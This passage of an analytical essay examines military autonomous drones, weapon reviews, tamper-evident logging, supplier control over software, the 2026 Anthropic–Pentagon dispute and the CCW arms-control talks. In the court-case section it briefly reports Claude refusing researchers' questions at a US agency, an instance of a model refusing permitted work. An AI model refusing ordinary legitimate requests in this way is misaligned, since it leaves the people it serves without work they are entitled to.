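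In 2022, China proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by five features: they are lethal, no person intervenes at any stage, nobody can stop them, they kill indiscriminately, and they evolve beyond human expectations. Taken together, these criteria would ban hardly any weapon that a military would want. The ban would not cover the five drones, which lack several of these features because the operator can stop them. China publishes very little about how it reviews particular weapons.

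**Russia** has told the CCW's experts that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide how people control these weapons. Like China, it is bound by Article 36, but outsiders can't see whether its reviews have ever led it to change a drone.

**Israel** says that military lawyers review its new weapons. The dispute over Lavender shows what such a review can miss. A reviewer could decide that a database that helps analysts isn't a weapon. The reviewer also wouldn't see how officers use the system in practice, including the 20-second checks they described.

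**Ukraine** has shortened its procedure for admitting new drones to service since the full-scale invasion, because more soldiers would die during a slow review and troops quickly discover whether a drone works. It also awards units points for hits they can prove on video. The resulting archive is large but contains mostly successes, because units earn no points for footage of a drone mistaking a civilian truck for a military one or correctly leaving it alone.

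Secrecy makes these countries hard to rank. Britain, Australia and the United States publish far more than the others, so their shortcomings are easier to find.

### What a record must hold

When a strike goes wrong, investigators can reconstruct a shared decision only from what the drones and the headquarters recorded. Oktenli lists several things that a good record can show: when the sensors agreed, the probability the system gave to its conclusion, what drove that conclusion, the timing of each step, and whether the result wavered before it settled. For the five drones, an investigator would need somewhat more:

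| The investigator's question | What the record must hold |
|---|---|
| Did the drones confirm the match independently? | Each drone's own reading before it received the others' |
| Which rule was in force? | Software version, voting setting and working links on each drone |
| How sure was the software? | The probability for each reading, as well as the word "match" |
| Could the operator have known better? | What his screen showed, for how long, and what he pressed |
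| Did the update matter? | The original images, so that engineers can run the old version on them |
| Who knew about the dust? | The warning, and who received it |
| Is this a pattern? | The trucks that the drones examined and left alone |

Drones need to synchronise their clocks or number their messages so that their logs show the order of events. Suppose drone 1 logs a match at 5:40:02 and drone 2 logs one a second later. If their clocks can differ by two seconds, nobody can tell from those times which match came first, or whether drone 1 influenced drone 2.

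The record must also survive an attack in which drones destroy themselves. Five video streams of five megabits per second produce 3.75 gigabytes in 20 minutes, which is a lot to send over a jammed link. Engineers can protect the record against tampering with much less. A hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. Each fingerprint can include the one before it:

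$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, r_n)$$

Here $r_n$ is the new entry, $h_{n-1}$ is the previous fingerprint and $H$ is the hash function. Altering an old entry changes every later fingerprint, so an investigator can detect the change by comparing the last fingerprint with a copy kept elsewhere. At 32 bytes per drone per second, the fingerprints for the whole mission take up 192 kilobytes. But they can't restore video that burned with the drone. One of the five drones might have to stay back to store the others' video, which leaves four to attack.

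### Why a perfect log can still be wrong

Suppose the enemy fakes the satellite navigation signal so that all five drones calculate their position wrongly by two kilometres. They burn a truck outside the planner's area, but every log records it as inside. The fingerprints match, the clocks agree, and nobody has altered the logs, which accurately record the wrong positions the drones calculated.

Bayes' rule explains why better logging doesn't help with this. Let $G$ mean that the signal was genuine, $F$ that it was fake, and $R$ the record. Then

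$$\frac{P(G \mid R)}{P(F \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid G)}{P(R \mid F)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(F)}$$

If a skilled enemy can make the log look exactly as it would with a genuine signal, the first fraction on the right is 1, and reading the log doesn't change the investigator's odds. Logs from five drones are no more useful than one log if all five drones used the same signal.

Blycha and colleagues suggest that registering each version of the data would let militaries rely only on verified data in an attack. But a registry can verify only that nobody has changed a file, not whether the file was right to begin with or has since become outdated, as the database entry for the school in Minab had.

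Oktenli therefore treats the integrity of the inputs as a separate obligation from the consistency of the records, and says it is easier to forget. Meeting it requires evidence that the same enemy couldn't have faked in the same way. In the navigation case, an investigator could compare the logged position with the location of the wreck, or with the mapped position of a bridge seen in the video. The drones could make the second comparison themselves before attacking, if this were required.

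## What do the companies that build the systems control?

The ministry owns the five drones, but the firm that built their software decides much of what they do. The firm chose the training images, set the confidence level at which a drone reports a match, and wrote the update that the unit installed the night before the strike.

### What the overnight update could change

Recognition software gives each object a score and counts it as a match if the score reaches the confidence threshold. Suppose the firm lowers the default threshold in the update so that the drones miss fewer military trucks at dawn. Each drone now mistakes 10% of civilian trucks for military ones instead of 5%. If three of the five drones must agree and their errors are independent, the probability of a mistaken strike rises about sevenfold, from 0.0012 to 0.0086, even though the unit has not changed the composition rule.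 The firm's release note might accurately describe the change as "better detection in low light" without mentioning the higher risk.

The firm also sets the defaults for what the operator's screen shows, what the drones do when they lose contact, and how long they keep their video, unless the ministry asks for something else. Units can often change these settings, but they are unlikely to change ones they don't know about.

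The firm may also control the evidence. If only its engineers can read the drones' logs, an inquiry has to rely on people with an interest in finding that the software worked. If the drones need a new licence key from the firm every month, the firm can also ground them by withholding it. Even without such a key, it could stop sending updates, and the drones would gradually become easier to jam.

Some of this power comes from the customer. The firm could change the drones overnight only because the ministry's standing instructions required the unit to install every update it received.

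### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

In 2026, two American courts considered a supplier's power in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on another of its platforms and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

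The dispute then escalated quickly:

- On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.
- On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.
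- On 26 February Amodei publicly refused.
- On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth ordered the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.
- On 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote to Amodei about a new draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

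Anthropic sued five days later.

The company had different reasons for the two limits. It thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

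Michael argued that the terms gave Anthropic an "operational veto". His best evidence was a December meeting where, he said, the company's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. No commander could accept that in the middle of an operation. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude in one operation, though Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

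According to Anthropic's evidence, which the government didn't rebut, the company can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it can't alter a model or shut it down once the model is on military systems. To change a model, it must supply a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. The two limits were therefore promises that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. The Pentagon had more control over new versions of Claude than the unit had over the software in its five drones.

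Much less public evidence exists about what other laboratories accepted. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon as the talks with Anthropic collapsed. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the "safety layer" in that deal "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor, so this is weak evidence of what the layer does. Under Hegseth's January order, OpenAI's contract should permit any lawful use, which would leave the technical safety layer and the law as the main protections.

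### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It won in California and lost in Washington.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose sabotage or interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
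| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Why the court thought Hegseth acted | To punish the company for its public criticism | Because the company refused a contract term |
| Position in late November | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation in force, request for a rehearing pending |

Judge Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. She thought the law was aimed at secret sabotage, and that openly insisting on a contract term was nothing like it. She also pointed out that Michael was still negotiating with a company he had just called an unacceptable threat.

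According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the appeals court in Washington applied a broader law than she had, and held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access afterwards. The court didn't say she had misread her statute. By the time of the ruling, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

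The majority also relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Judge Lin had discussed what appears to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge in Washington thought this law required malicious intent too.

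The Pentagon's worry about unexpected refusals is reasonable. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If a model wrongly refuses one military request in 10,000, a test with 1,000 requests would miss the problem about 90% of the time, since $(1-0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.905$. But the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other black-box model, so the same worry applies equally to the suppliers that replace Anthropic. Unpredictability is also a good reason to keep such models out of autonomous weapons, which was half of what Anthropic had asked for.

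On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings before.

Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a risk and that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader ban than the two limits Judge Lin described.

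### May a private firm limit a lawful military use?

A company that builds a military AI system can refuse to give it certain capabilities. The ability to switch the system off while an army is using it is a very different kind of power. In much of the argument over Anthropic, people confused the two.

The case for letting suppliers set limits is strongest when the limit reflects what they know about their product. The drone firm warned the ministry about dust and poor light. If it had instead sold the drones on the condition that nobody used them within an hour of sunrise, and the ministry had told the planner, the farmer would probably not have lost his truck. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was mostly based on this kind of product knowledge, and the reason for it would weaken as models became more reliable. Its limit on surveillance was more of a political judgement, because better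 software would make mass surveillance easier.

One argument for state control is that voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. Another is that if six suppliers each add their own rules, a commander has to remember which tool forbids what. A firm that writes its conditions months earlier also can't take account of an enemy column that will reach a besieged town at dawn. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects when a supplier that the military can't do without keeps control over lawful uses.

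It therefore seems fair for a firm to refuse a sale and for a state to buy elsewhere. It is harder to say whether the state may also exclude the firm from other companies' contracts. The Pentagon argued that ending only its own contract would leave Claude in products that its contractors supply. That is a real problem, though Judge Lin noted that it was absent from the memo justifying the designation and that ordinary procurement rules seem to cover subcontractors. Anthropic replied in its request for a rehearing that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

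A large company may survive such a penalty, but a drone maker whose only customer is the ministry probably wouldn't, so it has a strong reason not to disclose its doubts about dust.

States also have good reason to worry about depending on one firm. Elon Musk said in 2023 that he had refused an emergency request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Sevastopol, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet. Ukraine had no comparable service to use instead.

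### Ukraine's many small makers

Ukraine depends much less on any one drone maker. It buys from hundreds of companies, many of them small. A state platform called Brave1 has connected developers with the military since 2023. Units earn points for confirmed hits and can exchange them for equipment on Brave1's online market. Pilots often tell engineers directly what went wrong, and some units modify drones in their own workshops. When Russia starts jamming a new frequency, a maker may have a fix within weeks.

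This gives Ukraine a quick way to tell the firm how its software performs in local conditions, which the five-drone unit lacks. It also limits the damage from a bad update, because a fault in one small company's software doesn't spread to the whole army unless several makers started from the same recognition model.

But this feedback, like the units' video archive, contains little about mistakes, because a pilot may never learn that a burnt truck belonged to a farmer. Suppose a maker releases a new version every two weeks, and a unit's drones, each acting alone, meet 20 civilian trucks in that time. Even if the software mistakes 5% of them for military trucks, the probability that it makes no mistakes at all is

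$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

So more than a third of the time, the unit would have nothing to report. By the next fortnight it would be using another version. At that rate, the unit would need almost six years to reach the 3,000 error-free encounters that the earlier calculation required.

Tracing a mistake is also harder. The frame may come from one company and the guidance module from another, and a soldier may have replaced the radio. A few months later, one of the companies may no longer exist. Makers could reduce this problem at little cost by giving each software version a number that the drone records at launch, and by depositing a copy with the ministry. They could do both without delaying an urgent fix.

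### Writing control into the contract

The ministry has its best chance to limit the firm's power before it pays. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) consider how states could use procurement to meet their legal duties and their promises about responsible AI. According to SIPRI, procurement can do this only if states deliberately design it to. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states adapt their buying processes, publish clear expectations for suppliers and discuss the subject internationally. A UNODA page for a briefing on their work explains that during procurement, militaries specify how people and machines will work together and carry out legal reviews. Contracts matter more because the Geneva text no longer covers design and development.

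For the five drones, a contract could include these terms:

| Term | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Performance | Separate error limits for water trucks, buses and other civilian vehicles, in dust and at dawn |
| Test data | Test pictures that the ministry keeps and the firm has never seen |
| Audit rights | Access to the training pictures and thresholds, and logs that investigators can read without the firm |
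| Incident reporting | A deadline for the firm and the unit to tell each other about mistakes |
| Updates | A list of every change to recognition or thresholds, fresh test results, and the right to keep or restore the old version |
| Withdrawal | Drones that keep working if the firm ends the contract, and a copy of the software for the ministry |

The term on updates would have made the most difference in the farmer's case, because any change large enough to need a new weapons review could wait for one. The secret test pictures would also help. If 100 of them showed water trucks, the old software would misidentify about five, while a version with the water-tank fault would misidentify nearly all of them. The ministry could discover this in an afternoon. If the firm had the same pictures, it could train the software on them, and a high score would then be little evidence that the software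 works on other pictures.

Secrecy laws make incident reporting hard to require by contract. If a firm sells the same recognition system to six countries and one of them discovers a fault, that country may classify the information and forbid the firm to tell the other five. A contract with one ministry can't override another country's secrecy law, so allies would have to agree among themselves to share such reports.

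These terms also cost money. A start-up with 12 employees may not bid if it has to keep six years of records, and a slower contract means soldiers wait longer for drones. The ministry also needs people who can use the rights it has paid for. An audit right, for example, is worth little if nobody at the ministry can tell a good set of training pictures from a bad one. SIPRI lists the shortage of military staff who understand AI among the main difficulties in buying it, along with the number of start-ups and other unfamiliar suppliers.

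### Code written with AI

The Pentagon's September 2026 software rules cover a newer kind of supplier, the company whose AI writes part of the code. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that developers remain "fully accountable" for code they generate or change with AI and must treat it as unverified input. They must check it for security flaws, safety problems and subtle bugs before adding it to a program. MeriTalk reports that suppliers of approved AI services must promise not to use government data to train outside models and must let officials audit how the services are used.

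The required record of models and versions could help the Pentagon find faulty software quickly. Suppose engineers discover that one version of a coding model often writes code that mishandles lost radio links. If each project has recorded which model and version it used, the Pentagon can find the affected programs within hours. Otherwise it would have to search all of its software, including programs whose authors have left.

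The rules would have helped the farmer less. If the firm had used AI to write the update, a person would have had to approve any changes to safety-critical functions. A careful reviewer might have noticed a lower threshold, which is a number in a file. But nobody can tell from reading the millions of learned numbers in a recogniser that it confuses water tanks with military trucks. Only tests with pictures of water tanks would reveal that. The rules also apply to the Pentagon's own organisations, so they would presumably bind an outside firm only if its contract required it.

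A rule that calls developers accountable doesn't change their legal liability, and American law protects military contractors from many claims. But under the rule, an engineer can no longer blame the AI for code he approved.

### Could the state keep the decisions?

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, use the Anthropic dispute to argue that states should treat commercial models as replaceable parts. They define decision sovereignty as a state's control over six things:

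1. what kinds of output may inform which actions;
2. which model handles each task, and what happens if it fails;
3. when a model changes, and whether the military can go back to the old one;
4. what the system refuses to do, and when it must consult a person;
5. the records;
6. final approval of any action.

Suppliers can weaken this control without meaning any harm, by building their own restrictions into a model, changing it in an update, threatening to withdraw it, or withholding the information that would explain its behaviour. Wei and Shu also warn that officers may gradually get used to what one company's model can and can't do, and come to regard its limits as normal.

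One proposal is for the state to own a layer of software between the models and any action. Models produce summaries or options in a common format. The software checks them against the state's rules, sends difficult cases to a person and records what happened. Buyers should ask whether a mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed a certification.

This is a sensible question to ask about the five drones, and the answer is probably no, because they have only one recogniser. The ministry could buy a second from another firm, but it would need to test both, and each replacement would invalidate some of the old test results. It would also need to check that the two firms hadn't trained their recognisers on the same pictures. Wei and Shu's proposal is conceptual, and they keep the internal workings of their design secret, so outsiders can't yet judge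 whether it would work at the speed of an attack.

State control also doesn't guarantee restraint. A ministry that controlled all six things could itself lower the confidence threshold or remove a supplier's limit on autonomous weapons, and no company could object.

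## What can arms control achieve?

If a ministry loosens its own limits, only its voters or other states can object. States have discussed common limits in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes, but none on autonomous weapons. After the Review Conference of November 2026, it probably won't have one before 2028.

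### From informal talks to a draft

In 2013 the parties asked their chair to call informal meetings of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The meetings ran from 2014 to 2016, and then a formal expert group took over. In 2019 it agreed on 11 guiding principles, ten of which had already appeared in the UN's *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). Under the principles, for example, IHL applies fully to these weapons, and people stay responsible for decisions because accountability can't pass to machines. The principles aren't binding, and almost any state could say that it already followed them.

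In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording allowed governments that opposed a treaty to help write a text that could later become one. The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, and worked on a single draft that he kept revising.

Support for negotiations based on that draft grew quickly. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, reported that 42 states were ready to negotiate in September 2025. By September 2026 there were 76, including 70 parties to the CCW, according to Human Rights Watch. Those 70 are more than half of the CCW's 128 parties, but the CCW decides by consensus, so any one party can block a decision.

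### What counts as an autonomous weapon?

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a person has set the target's parameters, or if its users only want to destroy objects. The five drones clearly fit this description, since the planner chose military trucks as the target type and the drones looked for one.

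A dispersed network is harder to classify. Suppose a satellite detects a truck, software at headquarters picks it as a target, and a drone 300 kilometres away destroys it, all without human intervention. The draft seems to cover this network even though its parts are far apart, because the test is whether they function together. A state could argue that the satellite isn't part of a weapon because it also forecasts floods. Delegates were still discussing alternatives to the draft's phrase "functionally integrated" in 2026, according to a UN transcript.

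The word "identify" also narrows the draft's definition, and Varella describes a dispute in September 2025 over whether to add it. SIPRI (2025) defines these weapons more broadly, as ones that select and apply force to targets, without requiring that they also identify them. Suppose an analyst labels 100 trucks as military and software then decides which of them to destroy, and when. Because a person identified the trucks, a government could argue that the system falls outside the draft, even though the software decided who would be attacked.

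Decision-support systems fall outside the draft's characterisation as long as a person must approve each target. The draft sets no minimum time for that approval, so the whole network is excluded even if an officer spends only 20 seconds on each name. This is a serious gap, because much of the public alarm comes from such systems. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) cites reports of harm from military AI in Gaza and Iran, and in the best-known of these cases people formally made the decision.

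The chair closed part of this gap on 4 September 2026, a few hours before the group adopted its final report. According to the UN transcript, he confirmed that the test is what a system can do, and that the group had considered and rejected wording based on a system's purpose or primary function. So a network with a setting that skips the officer's approval should count even when the officer is there. Ireland and Colombia treat his explanation as part of the outcome.

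He also explained a new exception for a "specific group of targets", meaning one, such as a particular formation, that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen themselves. The exception doesn't apply if the system chooses within a class of targets.

| Arrangement | Is it an autonomous weapon on the chair's reading? |
|---|---|
| Five drones search an area for any military truck | Yes |
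| A satellite, headquarters software and a drone act together with nobody intervening | Probably, if they count as functionally integrated |
| An officer must approve each target that the software ranks | No, however short the check |
| The same network has a setting that skips the officer | Probably |
| Drones can attack only a formation that officers picked | Probably not |
| Drones that can also search for themselves attack that formation | Unclear, since the capability test and the exception point in different directions |

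The last row could cause the most trouble in practice. When a formation of tanks scatters, drones that keep pursuing it have to decide which tanks belonged to it, so they are now choosing individual targets within a class.

### What disappeared in the last two days

On 3 September the chair circulated what he hoped would be nearly the final text. He had removed a paragraph on making and transferring weapons that can't comply with international humanitarian law, according to his own account in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Switzerland called the new text the minimum it could accept, while South Korea thought the group had reached its goal.

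Much more was then cut from the report. The next evening the chair proposed that the group "stop the clock", an old diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run past its deadline while officially ending on time, and the group adopted the report in the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on the changes. At a meeting the following week, Austria complained of "partly fundamental changes" that a few delegations had brought at the last minute, according to the UN transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but governments as different as Norway, France and Cuba described many of the same cuts.

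| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Adopted report | Bearing on the five drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable effects | Prohibits use if nobody can anticipate and limit the effects as IHL requires | No separate prohibition | An untested update makes effects harder to anticipate |
| Modified weapons | States should review changes that significantly affect targeting | Absent | The update the night before |
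| Changes during a mission | The system can't significantly change its mission parameters without a person | Absent | Drones that lose contact and widen their search |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account here as well as in use | References removed | The firm's choice of training pictures |
| Manufacture and transfer | States refrain from making or transferring weapons that can't comply with IHL | Absent | A country that sells the drones |
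| Ethics | People give due regard to ethical considerations | Reference removed | Little direct effect |
| Responsibility | Can't pass to machines | Still there | Somebody stays responsible, but the text can't tell us who |

References to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability have moved in and out of the draft. Brazil said that every earlier version had referred to reliability, predictability and traceability, but the December draft does not. Acheson (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that participants in a January consultation pointed this out. By July the draft had a paragraph on all four, which the ICRC called essential, but it was removed in September.

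These cuts matter because the remaining rules mostly cover the use of a weapon. They apply to the planner, the commander and the operator, but much less to the people who choose the training images, set the confidence threshold and write the updates. A government that wants to control those choices has to do so through its own reviews and contracts.

The legal losses are smaller than they look. States party to Additional Protocol I must still review new weapons, and existing law already prohibits indiscriminate ones. The chair also acknowledged that some delegations don't regard the four terms as agreed in international humanitarian law. Their doubts about explainability are reasonable, since a recognition system that nobody can fully explain might still make fewer mistakes than a simpler one. Dropping traceability is much harder to justify, because a drone can record its readings no matter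 how its software works.

The report affirms that complying with the law requires control and human judgement. The December draft had "human judgement and control". In the new order, "human" strictly describes only the judgement, so a determined lawyer might argue that a machine could exercise some of the control. France, however, understood the report to mean that humans exercise control, and Italy added that they may do so directly or indirectly. Turkey stated for the record that the wording does not require constant, direct control of a weapon in every phase.

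Parts of the accountability paragraphs were also kept. The December draft called for training, internal investigations, individual accountability and displays that people can understand. On 3 September the chair shortened one of the last paragraphs to its main point so that it wouldn't interfere in states' internal affairs. France lists how to implement accountability in practice among the issues still to be settled.

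Even the fuller version of the principle would have helped the farmer only a little, because it holds states and individuals accountable "for their decisions with regard to LAWS", and nobody decided to burn a water truck. An effective investigation would have helped him more.

### What the governments want

Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. At the September meeting, it repeated that existing law and national methods of control are enough, and added that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. The last point is a good one if the weapons make fewer mistakes than soldiers, which is a reason to measure their mistakes. Russia publishes almost nothing that would let anyone do so.

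The United States made a more technical case in September. It said the group hadn't had time to agree on how IHL applies in detail or on when modified weapons need a review. It wanted a mandate lasting several years, more sessions, subgroups of legal and technical experts, and voluntary exchanges of national practice. In November it proposed spending five years discussing non-binding guidelines, according to KIOS's *Killer robots* (2026). The unsettled question of scattered tanks shows that some of this work is necessary. But five years is a long time for software, since a firm that updates its drones every two weeks would release 130 versions before the guidelines were ready.

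Israel also opposes binding rules, but in September it said only that the report shouldn't prejudge what kind of instrument follows and that the CCW is the right place to talk. India, which explained its position more fully, worries that a new framework could stigmatise a technology with legitimate uses, and said that states "inhabit different security realities".

China's position is unclear. In September it supported developing rules within the convention by consensus, but in October it abstained on a resolution calling for negotiations. RBC-Ukraine, drawing on The Guardian, nevertheless lists it among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to. In The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde calls this "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China loses little by being ambiguous, because the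 ban it proposed in 2022 was so narrow.

Press reports disagree about whether France and Germany supported binding rules. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* cites an NPR report that both wanted a strict timetable for them, while RBC-Ukraine reports that both opposed a binding law. Their own statements in September fell between these accounts. France preferred a mandate to negotiate but was ready to accept something else, and Germany asked for a "meaningful instrument" without saying it should be binding.

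Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations at once and wanted a treaty within a year. They argued mainly that another round of discussion wouldn't settle anything that ten years of discussion had left open. Norway similarly argued that states could resolve the remaining points during the negotiations.

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently predict, and those that target people. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a machine could attack people without a significant risk of hitting civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It would let other autonomous weapons target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. That would exclude a civilian bus, which may be a lawful target while carrying troops in the morning but may be full of commuters by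 the afternoon.

Neither the ban on targeting people nor the limit to military objects would have protected the farmer's truck, because the drones were searching for military trucks and misidentified it as one. The ban on unpredictable weapons might have protected it, if states agreed that a recogniser with an untested update counted as unpredictable.

Stop Killer Robots also wants to prohibit weapons that target people, and it worries that the talks have narrowed to compliance with existing law. It counts 130 states in favour of a binding treaty. In October, 163 states voted for the resolution on negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained. The resolution went further than the General Assembly's resolution of the previous year, which had mentioned only "a view to future negotiations",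 but it can't oblige anyone to negotiate.

### Two more years

The Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026 and stalled the same morning, when Russia blocked the agenda over the role that observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, would play in the debate. IBTimes UK reports that Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end and that no other state backed it.

On 21 November, delegates compromised by agreeing to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing Swiss radio, quotes the conference president, Julien Thöni, as saying that some delegations had refused the word "negotiate". The expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

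Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement to hold more UN talks a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, Anews reported. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, complained that states would just be talking for a 14th year, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

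I think the result is a little better than its critics say, because the task has moved from listing the elements of an instrument to writing it. But every government that removed something in September can do so again, and nothing obliges them to finish.

The 70 parties that want negotiations have another way to begin them. Under Article 8 of the convention, a state can propose a protocol, and the UN must convene a conference if a majority of the parties, 65 of the 128, agree. Stop Killer Robots recommends this route, and Panama told the September meeting that it was worth exploring. But Article 8 has such a conference adopt protocols in the same way as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so a majority might still be unable to adopt a protocol.

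States could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. Singapore warned in September that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. South Africa, which wants negotiations, also argued against moving them. The argument for moving them is that the CCW has kept the states with the most capable weapons in the talks but has so far not got them to accept a limit.

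### Pledges that bind nobody

In February 2023, the United States launched a less demanding effort, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia haven't. It covers all military AI, including the decision-support systems that the Geneva text leaves out.

The declaration also covers several choices that the Geneva report no longer mentions. Endorsing states should use data sources and design procedures that their own defence staff can audit, test systems throughout their life cycle, and check that continually updated software hasn't lost its safety features. That last risk is almost exactly the farmer's problem. The United States had therefore already promoted, as a voluntary promise, much of what it helped to remove from a text that might have become law. The declaration requires no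 inspections or reporting, so nobody outside a ministry can tell whether the ministry is keeping the promise.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in the same month in The Hague, where the United States and China both supported the call to action. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 states endorsed a "blueprint for action", but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of 20 principles, and both the United States and China declined. Voluntary agreements are supposed to attract states that fear binding ones, so the refusal of the two most important of these states is a poor sign.

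### What could an inspector see?

Even if states agreed that a person must approve every strike, compliance would be hard to verify. An inspector who visits a unit can count its drones but can't tell by looking whether they wait for approval, because the difference may be a single setting.

She could examine the software instead. Suppose a state declares that all 10,000 of its drones need approval, and she checks 200 at random and finds nothing wrong. If a fraction $f$ of the drones broke the rule, the probability of missing all of them would be about $(1-f)^{200}$, which falls below 5% once $f$ reaches 1.5%. She can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 150 drones break the rule today, but the unit could install an update on all 10,000 that night. By contrast, a state would need months to build new missile silos, and satellites would probably see them.

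**Sealed records.** The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that inspectors should check what happened in past attacks. For each attack, the state would store a file of what the operator saw and did. It would give an international body only a digital fingerprint of the file, like the one that protects a drone's own log, which reveals no secrets. The body could later ask to open particular files, for instance after a complaint, and check them against their fingerprints.

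Random checks would work quite well here. If 2% of a state's attacks had no human approval and the body opened 150 files, the probability of finding at least one violation would be

$$1 - 0.98^{150} \approx 0.95$$

This assumes that the state made a file for every attack. It could leave out the attacks it wanted to hide, so the treaty would have to treat any strike without a fingerprint as a violation. A truck burnt at 5:40 with no matching entry would then be evidence of a violation, if somebody could prove whose drones had burned it.

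A sealed record also shows only that a person took part. The strike on the farmer's truck might comply with a rule requiring human supervision even though the operator saw only the word "match".

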